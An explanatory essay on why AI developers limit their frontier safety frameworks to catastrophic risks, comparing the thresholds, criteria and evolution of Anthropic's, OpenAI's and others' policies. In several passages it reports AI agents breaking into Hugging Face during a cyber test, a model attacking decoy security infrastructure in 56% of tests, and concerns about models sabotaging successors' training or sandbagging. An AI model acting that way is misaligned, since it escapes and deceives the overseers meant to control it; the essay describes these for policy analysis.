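# Why AI developers limit their frontier safety frameworks to catastrophic risks

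## What frontier safety frameworks are and which harms they cover

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and what the developer will do once a model has them. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks.

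Nearly all these policies cover only harm on the largest scale: weapons that could kill great numbers of people, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. AI products can also do plenty of damage on a much smaller scale. People use them for fraud and propaganda, and some users come to rely on a chatbot in ways that hurt them. Developers handle these harms outside the frameworks, mostly through usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, and trust-and-safety teams, which detect and act on misuse after release. Developers give several reasons for keeping the frameworks narrow, most of which depend on what a framework requires a company to do.

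### How a framework works

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares frontier safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR finds that they share parts such as conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing, but that each reflects its own approach to risk. A framework's steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where they come in a fixed order.

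Developers start with a threat model, a specific account of how a model's ability could lead to a particular harm, and through whom. In one of OpenAI's threat models, roughly, someone with only a basic technical background uses a model's help to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and terror attacks by small groups become more likely and more frequent.

OpenAI uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become real. There are two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route without ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what tools offered in 2021. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous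 new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers before releasing it. For each evaluation, the company sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If doubt remains, it can order what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. To find the most that a determined adversary could extract, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. It still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

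The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are good enough, considering malicious users and misaligned models separately. For malicious users, the company might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under clever prompting, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only trusted customers have access. For a misaligned model, one that acts on goals its developers did not intend, it might argue that the model cannot act on its own long enough to do serious damage, or that people and other AI systems monitor it and can stop it.

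In the last step, OpenAI's leadership makes a decision based on the advisory group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

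OpenAI went through this sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Its earlier models had reached High at most. OpenAI tightened its security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls. In this case, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*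 confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first.

OpenAI still released the model's successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, in November, although the assessment quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts both at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Reaching a threshold in these policies therefore triggers extra work, not a ban. Adding a harm to a framework would require a threat model, a threshold, a set of tests, a safeguards case and a sign-off for each new model that might come near the threshold, but it would not outlaw models that can cause the harm.

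Anthropic has moved away from this pattern. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company keeps the thresholds but no longer tries to specify in advance the exact tests that will determine whether a model has crossed one. It asks instead for "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and it publishes its own arguments in periodic Risk Reports. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the case about misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims, followed by a list of ways the argument could fail. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient. This approach relies more on judgement and less on test scores than OpenAI's does.

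### From 2023 to the versions in force

In the RSP of September 2023, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits to some lapses during the first year, such as finishing one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The lapses were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, but they suggest how much labour even a short list of dangers demands.

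Two revisions in spring 2025 adjusted thresholds and security standards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, which it said drew on more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). Under the older versions, Anthropic had committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The largest change is that the policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of others from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry and says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Four smaller updates came between April and July, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

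OpenAI's framework has changed less often. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced that it was developing a framework and that a new Preparedness team would run it. The company described the framework as a complement to its existing safety work, so from the beginning the framework was for the worst outcomes and other teams handled the rest. OpenAI (2023) published the first version on 18 December, and it covers "catastrophic risks" from increasingly powerful models.

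In version 2, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI adopted "severe harm" as its main term, quantified it, and for the first time gave explicit criteria for what belongs in the framework. It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which had played no part in practice. It also removed persuasion from the list of dangers and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier. Version 2 is still the latest that OpenAI has published, although Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is rewriting it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still organises its tests by the three areas of capability that OpenAI chose in 2025.

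### Which harms, and how large

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, the two oldest, differ both in what they cover and in how they define a harm large enough to count.

| | Anthropic: RSP 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the harm in scope | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm |
| Stated size | No general figure. Examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. For novel weapons, the yardstick is COVID-19 or worse | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
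| Areas with thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself (for now Anthropic's evaluations focus on AI research alone) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Areas under study | No separate tier | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging (underperforming in tests); autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
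| Where other harms go | Usage Policy; research on societal impacts | Other parts of OpenAI's safety work, including its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse |

Financial losses alone can meet OpenAI's definition. Fraud that cost the world a few hundred billion dollars would be large enough, even if no single victim lost very much. OpenAI therefore needs its other criteria to limit the framework to sudden disasters that kill people.

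Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one. Its examples, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", appear to set a higher bar than OpenAI's, since an attack that killed five thousand people would be horrific without destabilising the world. Anthropic comes closest to giving a measure of severity in another footnote, on novel chemical and biological weapons, where it says it has in mind events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Leaving out a number means nobody has to pretend to forecast a death toll, but it also gives outsiders little to hold the company to when they think it has left out a risk.

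The lists overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers them. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned systems that could sabotage the work of people who rely on them. OpenAI treats much of this risk as an area for study, or requires safeguards against it once a model is dangerous for some other reason.

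Both companies also cover the automation of AI research, which is not itself a harm. Anthropic would count its threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double its former rate and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The companies worry that the other dangers would then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them, and OpenAI adds that its oversight methods might no longer keep up. In these documents, "catastrophic" covers conditions that could lead to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

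Governments have begun to write their own definitions of catastrophic risk, so some developers now maintain a second document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new document's risk tiers are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI does not track harmful manipulation under the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

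### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how a danger earns a place. It calls the areas it follows most closely Tracked Categories, and it tests for them before each release that the framework covers. To become one, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these conditions:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm in that area.
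2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model that would end in severe harm, by the definition of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources but without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
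5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms at once, or those harms are bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

In a footnote OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing the criteria in part. Meta, too, requires a risk to be net new.

"Net new" is the condition most open to misreading. Under OpenAI's definition, the outcome must be out of reach as described, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Chemical terrorism can therefore meet the condition, even though terrorists had used chemical weapons long before 2021. An attack that once took a trained team counts as new if it now takes one novice. This wording is generous, and whether an outcome counts as new depends a good deal on how it is described. For example, mass-produced propaganda would arguably count if it were described as a personal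 conversation with each of ten million voters for the price of a small advertising campaign, but not if it were described only as propaganda.

The fifth condition also contains an "or", so a slow harm can meet it if nothing could be done to stop or repair the harm. The condition excludes only harms that build up gradually and could still be put right.

A risk must meet all five conditions, so severe potential harm is necessary but not sufficient for full tracking under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI does not doubt the severity of nuclear weapons, for example, but says the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It therefore placed nuclear and radiological capabilities among its Research Categories, the tier for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. It promises to develop threat models and better tests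 for this area, and may later promote it to full tracking.

### Three grades of evidence for a reason

Developers seldom explain their choice of scope in one place, and some explanations deserve more weight than others. The best evidence that a company holds a reason is that it wrote the reason into its framework. OpenAI writes in its framework that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic writes in the RSP that it wants to keep the policy to its most central measures instead of expanding it to meet every obligation the company faces. Both companies log their revisions publicly and let staff report breaches of the policy, which makes it awkward to drop such a passage quietly. These are still the companies' own accounts, and a company can publish a sincere reason that was not the deciding one.

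Companies also give reasons in blog posts, interviews and testimony to legislators. OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2. The statement fits the text of the framework, but the announcement was written to present the change well. Statements like this are most useful where the framework gives a rule without explaining it.

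Reasons that other people attribute to a company are the weakest evidence. Constantin, for example, says two events pushed OpenAI to rewrite its framework: the finding about Astra, and a break-in by an unreleased model at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That may well be right, but it is a journalist's account of a company's motives. The same caution applies when a critic says that a developer left out a harm to save money or release a product sooner. Companies are unlikely to put such a motive in writing, so the lack of an admission does not refute the critic. But the claim still needs support from what the company did: which harms it dropped, when, and what it built to deal with them instead.

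## The argument from severity and irreversibility

The first reason for the limit is the size of the harms. OpenAI set its high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". When it revised its framework in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) similarly said that it had designed the policy to address risks "in proportion to their severity". It had also sharpened its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from high-impact capabilities and complements the company's other safety practices.

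Anthropic explained this reasoning most fully in the March 2025 version of its RSP, which it has since replaced. It wrote that its approach to risk should be "proportional". It argued that by applying its strictest safeguards to the models that posed greater risk and allowing more flexibility for the rest, it could use its resources efficiently and avoid slowing progress unnecessarily. In the current policy, Anthropic simply says that it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

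Meta offers the least explanation, giving no argument for the limit in the passages that describe what its frameworks cover. Its *Frontier AI Framework* aimed to keep the risk of catastrophic outcomes within tolerable levels, as one part of a wider governance programme. The successor, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers "severe, large-scale outcomes" in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

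Proportional attention alone would not produce a list of only catastrophes. A risk one hundredth as bad as another would still get a hundredth of the effort. A developer could include fraud in its framework with a light test and a light safeguard. Anthropic's 2025 policy had something like this in its lowest tier, which required every model to have training against harmful behaviour, automated detection of misuse and an enforced usage policy. The magnitude of a risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how often it recurs, so small injuries to millions of users can add up to more harm than a single disaster. To justify a separate policy for catastrophes, developers also need to argue that some harms leave no chance for correction.

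### Why some harms need a check before release

The pieces of this argument are scattered across the developers' documents. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Most faults in a product come to light through use, and the developer can then fix them or withdraw the product.
2. Some harms are complete, or past stopping, before anyone can respond.
3. Only precautions taken beforehand can reduce harms of that kind, so the developer needs a check that can stop a release.
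4. Such a check is expensive, so the developer should keep it for the harms that need it.

OpenAI comes close to stating the third step. In its announcement of version 2, it said a capability that meets its five criteria is a priority "to prepare in advance". The framework also gives a reason to think some harms fit the second step. OpenAI warns that a model that helped an expert create a new pathogen could lead to millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards".

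Anthropic reasoned similarly about weapons in 2025. A model that helped people with basic technical training make them could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. In the same document, Anthropic was more lenient about cyberattacks. It listed them for further study and left itself free to test for them before or after release. It thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities. So the case for an advance check depended both on how bad an attack would be and on whether anyone could block it.

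OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how burdensome strict safeguards can be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to research, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Some of this work followed from the break-in at Hugging Face, so the framework alone does not account for all of the burden. Even so, measures this disruptive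 would be out of proportion to lesser harms, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice.

Suppose a fault in a chatbot harms 10 people a day until the developer fixes it. If the developer notices after 14 days and takes 7 more to fix it, the fault harms 10 × (14 + 7) = 210 people. If the developer notices after 3 days instead, it harms 10 × (3 + 7) = 100, because each day saved spares 10 people.

Suppose someone uses a model to carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people in an afternoon. The developer might find the cause within an hour and fix it by evening. That could help prevent a second attack, but only measures taken beforehand could have reduced the death toll of the first.

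The two harms in the example call for different tools, but whether the attack deserves more effort also depends on how likely it is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chatbot's victims die too. Cutting the time the developer takes to notice the fault from 14 days to 7 would then save 70 lives. An advance check that halves the chance of an attack would save 50 lives on average if that chance was 1% to begin with, and 500 if it was 10%. A developer that wants to justify its priorities by severity therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the probabilities, which is mostly a matter of judgement for events that have never happened.

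The example also assumes that somebody is looking for the fault. If nobody noticed it for three years, it would harm 10,950 people, more than the attack would. In practice, a harm is correctable only if someone has the job of finding it and the authority to fix it, so the first step of the argument is partly a claim about the developer's competence.

Real attacks also take longer than an afternoon to prepare. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from ideation to release, and an attacker who consulted a model at every stage might leave a long trail of suspicious conversations. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that a developer can withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers, and would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happened. OpenAI relies on a similar idea when it counts usage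 monitoring as a safeguard.

The objection is a good one for models that stay on the developer's servers. It fails once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) have been published or stolen, because nobody can recall the copies. It also assumes that small-scale misuse comes first, but the first attack with a contagious pathogen may already be large. Monitoring can only stop an attacker if the developer has built and tested it before the attacker gets access. The argument therefore supports having a reliable way to prevent the attack in place on the day of release, which does not always require holding the model back.

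Some damage is hard to correct because nobody knows about it. In setting out its threshold for misaligned systems, Anthropic remarks in passing that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Its main near-term worry is that AI systems used inside AI companies might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence that people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The damage might take years to appear. Correction after release would fail because nobody would know it was needed, even though, unlike in the attack, there would be plenty of time for it.

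### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, releasing models in stages, watching how people use them, and applying the lessons to the next release. This appears to conflict with a policy of stopping dangerous models in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credits practical experience with iterative deployment for improvements in the company's safety work. It also says that the company is becoming more careful as its systems approach artificial general intelligence, especially about catastrophic risk.

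A footnote in the 2025 version partly reconciles the two. OpenAI writes that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks of severe harm may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether a model can help start a pandemic, because it works well only when the errors are small, as they can be when improving a product.

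OpenAI's handling of persuasion follows this division. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and monitor the use of released models for violations. This makes sense if OpenAI can detect misuse and stop it before it does much harm.

Developers may learn little about the most severe risks from a record without disasters, because they cannot have experience with abilities that no model has yet. OpenAI explains that until 2025 it was confident its models were safe to release in the areas it tracked because the models' abilities were limited. Its tests suggested that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The absence of disasters in those years was therefore no evidence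 that the safeguards worked, since nothing had tested them. Google DeepMind (2024) likewise wrote its first framework for risks that it considered beyond the abilities of existing models, hoping to be prepared when those risks arose.

OpenAI has still learned from experience about one of its catastrophic risks. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. OpenAI then built tests with decoy targets to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did. The tests were artificial and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, but they were prompted by a real failure, which OpenAI could learn from because it was small.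 Such failures are valuable warnings, but it would be rash to count on one before every large failure.

The break-in also shows that a check at release can come too late, because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The framework already requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI now wants to go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This follows from the argument from irreversibility. If a harm can't be corrected, the check has to come before the harm could first happen, and for a capable agent with network access, that may be during training.

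Developers can also combine the two methods. After OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, it planned to offer the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and only later to more defenders. It expected the safeguards at launch to hinder users more than it ultimately intended, and it could then use what it learned to relax them. Starting strict is practical because a developer can loosen an excessive restriction the following week but cannot take back dangerous help it has already given.

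### Individual and societal irreversibility

A harm can be irremediable without being a disaster. If a chatbot's bad medical advice kills one patient, no later update will help that patient. Such a death would meet OpenAI's fifth criterion taken on its own, since the harm is immediate and nobody can undo it. The framework excludes the death because it separately requires harms to be severe, and one death falls far short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition. The fifth criterion also refers back to that definition by asking whether the outcome's "severe harms" are immediate or inevitable, so OpenAI in effect judges irreversibility at the scale of society.

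No developer appears to have defended this reading explicitly. OpenAI's remark about societal safeguards against a new pathogen comes close, as does Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to the destabilisation of global systems. Both indicate the scale of harm the company has in mind, but neither gives a reason why one person's irreversible loss should count differently.

The best defence is probably that the test for including a harm in a framework is whether people can stop it from continuing, not whether they can undo the harm to its victims. After the patient's death, the family can sue, journalists can investigate, the developer can retrain the model, and regulators can step in. These responses can't bring the patient back, but they can prevent similar deaths. In this sense, a harm is remediable for society when the institutions that correct mistakes still work and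 have time to act. A pandemic worse than COVID-19 could overwhelm those institutions, and an AI system that had escaped human control might prevent them from working.

The defence is also practical, because a product with enough users, such as a car or a kitchen knife, will probably play some part in somebody's death, however careful its maker is. If the risk of one irreversible injury were enough to trigger the framework, every widely used model would trigger it, and the criterion would no longer separate especially dangerous models from ordinary ones.

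This defence suits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people without destroying society's ability to correct its mistakes, and governments responded by changing airport security and requiring stronger cockpit doors. Economic losses are an even bigger problem for OpenAI, because money is the easiest kind of loss to make good. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion could still meet the criterion, but because its effects would be immediate, not because they would be irreversible.

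Other industries require safety checks in advance even when the possible harm is smaller. Regulators demand trials of a new medicine before it goes on sale, although they could let companies sell it and withdraw it if patients died. Aviation authorities certify an airliner before it carries passengers, although a crash typically kills at most a few hundred people, well below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI itself says it would like to emulate the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

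The comparison is imperfect because a drug has a known set of intended uses, while a general-purpose model can do almost anything, which may make it impractical to test in advance for every smaller harm. But that is an argument about cost and feasibility, and a developer would have to make it for each harm separately. For example, it might be practical to test before every release whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to suicidal users, and the deaths this could prevent are as irreversible as any others.

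## The argument that catastrophic risks are new and can be tested for

A harm can be severe and irreversible without having much to do with AI. OpenAI therefore also requires that a risk be "net new" because of frontier models, that it can trace how a model would lead to the harm, and that it can test for the ability involved. A related argument is that more familiar harms already had laws and regulators, while dangerous model capabilities had none.

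### What a model adds to a risk

A developer decides whether a risk is net new by comparing what people can do with frontier AI to what they could do without it. If a search engine would help an attacker just as much, withholding the model doesn't reduce the risk. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), it calls net new risk heightened marginal risk, and says a model must be more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" to create it. For example, a model might let unskilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before.

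To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 unskilled people try to make a chemical weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success with ordinary tools. On average, one succeeds. If a model raises the chance to 1%, an average of ten succeed, so the model accounts for nine of the ten successes.

Now suppose fraudsters send a familiar scam email to a million people, and 2% fall for it. If a model's better prose raises that to 2.1%, the number of victims goes from 20,000 to 21,000, and the model accounts for fewer than 5% of them. A developer whose model refused both requests would prevent 90% of the attacks but hardly any of the fraud.

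Read literally, OpenAI's rule would exclude even the weapon, because a 0.1% chance is not zero. But OpenAI treats newness as a matter of degree in its High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model meets that threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and OpenAI doesn't quantify "meaningful".

The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological and chemical weapons to the help people could get from tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 2021, but a fixed baseline keeps each model from being compared only with the previous one. If each of ten successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 26% over the one before, no single step would look alarming, but the tenth model would make success about ten times as likely as it was at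 the start (1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10). The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep".

The Forum also points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. If novices can already get the same help from a rival's model, one company's refusal prevents little harm. OpenAI addresses this by using the 2021 comparison to judge whether a model is dangerous, and considering rivals' releases only when it sets the level of safeguards. A danger therefore stays on OpenAI's list even after other companies' models can cause it.

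A harder problem for the argument is that AI can turn an old harm into a new one by making it cheaper to cause. In the fraud example, the success rate barely changed. But suppose the model also writes messages and answers replies so cheaply that the fraudsters can reach 50 million people for what they used to spend on one million. At a 2.1% success rate, they would have 1,050,000 victims instead of 20,000. Under OpenAI's definition, fraud on that scale could count as new.

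Hacking is an old crime, but OpenAI set its High threshold for cybersecurity partly because models could scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks". In October 2026, its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described AI as changing "the speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity". The fact that fraud is also an old crime therefore can't by itself explain why the framework excludes it.

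The best reply is that making scam messages easier to produce may not lead to proportionally more victims. Fraudsters also need bank accounts to receive the money and a way to move it before anyone freezes it. If a shortage of accounts is what limits fraud, a model that writes emails changes little. That may be true of only some frauds, and a developer would need evidence to tell which. If a model did remove the limit, OpenAI would need another reason to leave fraud out, such as that banks and police can still respond in time.

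### Harms that already have laws

Discrimination, defamation, breaches of privacy and consumer deception were illegal in many countries long before chatbots existed. A bank cannot escape discrimination law by leaving its lending decisions to a model. But when Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, neither American nor EU law required developers to test whether their models could help someone make a weapon. According to this argument, a company should use its framework to fill that gap and leave the other harms to courts and regulators.

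Catastrophic outcomes were already illegal. Murder is a crime everywhere, and treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. The argument is stronger as a claim about the limits of what the law can do after a disaster. Fines and compensation can work when the victims are alive to sue and the company can pay, but few companies could pay for a disaster that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The threat of prison also does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die.

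However, there is little evidence that developers limit their frameworks for this reason. The argument is better known from general debates over AI regulation than from the developers' own documents. OpenAI does not include it among its five criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum does not list it among the features that make a risk suitable for a framework. It is one of the reasons that other people give on the developers' behalf, and those reasons deserve the least weight.

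The Frontier Model Forum comes close to arguing the opposite. It observes that international laws and norms may already exist for extreme risks, but not necessarily for other AI risks, which different cultures may see differently. The Forum thinks broad agreement about extreme risks makes them better suited to safety engineering methods, such as defined risk thresholds.

OpenAI has come closer to this claim in its advice to lawmakers, but that advice supports only half of it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, predicts that AI systems which speed up AI development will create challenges "that existing institutions are not equipped to address". This fits the idea that dangerous capabilities lacked oversight. The paper is good evidence of what OpenAI wants from Congress, but weaker evidence of how the company chose its categories a year earlier.

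On the other half of the argument, that existing law is enough for everyday harms, OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position. Its *Public policy agenda* (2026), published the next day, asks for new or updated laws on several of these harms. OpenAI wants statutes on child sexual abuse material to "clearly cover" AI-generated images, and it supports making it a crime to distribute fake intimate images of people without their consent.

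One developer, xAI, does rely on existing rules, but for a catastrophic risk. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI says that it does not test for nuclear or radiological capabilities, citing "strong existing nonproliferation and counterproliferation regimes" as grounds for thinking that its models generally pose a low risk of enabling malicious use. If good rules are a reason not to test for a harm, that reason can apply to harms of any size, depending on how well the rules work and when they take effect. For example, controls on uranium can stop a bomb maker before an attack, whereas a defamation suit begins after the damage.

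Existing law may also provide a remedy too late or fail to hold the developer responsible. A lawsuit over a biased hiring tool can take years, and employers may keep using the tool in the meantime. The law often places the main responsibility on the employer who rejects the applicant or the fraudster who sends a scam message. The developer may have no dealings with the victim, and courts are still working out when developers are liable for what their models produce.

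OpenAI's proposals for protecting teenagers address both weaknesses by making the company that provides the AI responsible for acting in advance. OpenAI supports laws that would require AI companies to assess risks to young users regularly and put safeguards in place "before harm occurs", with independent audits to check the results.

Someone who favours a narrow framework could reply that legislators should close the gaps in the law. A procedure for holding back a dangerous model is poorly suited to regulating hiring or lending, where the danger depends mostly on how the employer or bank uses the model. This is a fair defence of the narrow scope, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that these harms are already under control, and people still need some protection until legislators act.

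### Why a threshold needs a causal path and a test

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be plausible helps to keep speculation out of the framework. A developer must be able to describe how a model's ability could lead to the harm. For a chemical weapon, a novice might repeatedly fail to make a toxic substance, learn from a model what went wrong, and then succeed and release it. The path need not be likely. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some possible disasters are bad enough to justify including improbable scenarios, although developers have limited evidence about them and must take care not to become "overly speculative".

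Developers require a risk to be measurable because, without a good test, they could not tell when a model had crossed the threshold and might have to apply their most expensive safeguards to every model or to none. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work and whether it can use tools to order materials over the internet. A high score is informative because a novice might otherwise fail at these steps.

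When it announced version 2, OpenAI described its Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations". Similarly, Meta's current framework names some potentially catastrophic outcomes that Meta will not treat as catastrophic under the framework until more research allows them to be "rigorously measured".

OpenAI suspected that its Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity, and confirmed it with more evaluations in under four weeks. For some other dangers, no amount of extra testing by the company could have settled the question so quickly.

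### Why OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a research list

Nuclear weapons are one of those dangers. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological risks together with biological and chemical ones, and it did test for them. For o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists to question a version without safety training. It also gave its models 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, including enrichment and the theft of nuclear material, and another 87 that called for expert and tacit knowledge. On the first set, o1 did 20% better than GPT-4o, an older model.

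These questions test knowledge of nuclear engineering, which isn't enough to build a bomb. OpenAI explains in version 2 of its framework that basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. An evaluator without access to the classified information can't tell whether a model's answers supply that expertise, so a score of 80% might mean that the model is close to being dangerous or only that it has mastered the textbooks. OpenAI therefore thinks a full study needs a classified setting.

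OpenAI also gave a reason that has more to do with plausibility. A bomb maker needs specialised equipment and fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium, and a chatbot can supply neither. If these requirements are a strong enough barrier, nuclear weapons might belong on the lower list even if OpenAI had a perfect test.

Both reasons apply less well to radiological weapons than to nuclear ones. A dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, needs neither fissile material nor a secret warhead design. OpenAI calls the radiological risks "related but distinct" and plans to put nuclear research first because nuclear weapons would probably do much more harm. This may be a sensible order of work, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI can't test whether its models would help someone build a dirty bomb.

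After the change, OpenAI still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making these weapons and tests whether its models refuse to answer them. But it no longer sets a threshold for this danger in advance. If a model could give meaningful help with such a weapon, OpenAI says it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it doesn't specify what standard they would have to meet.

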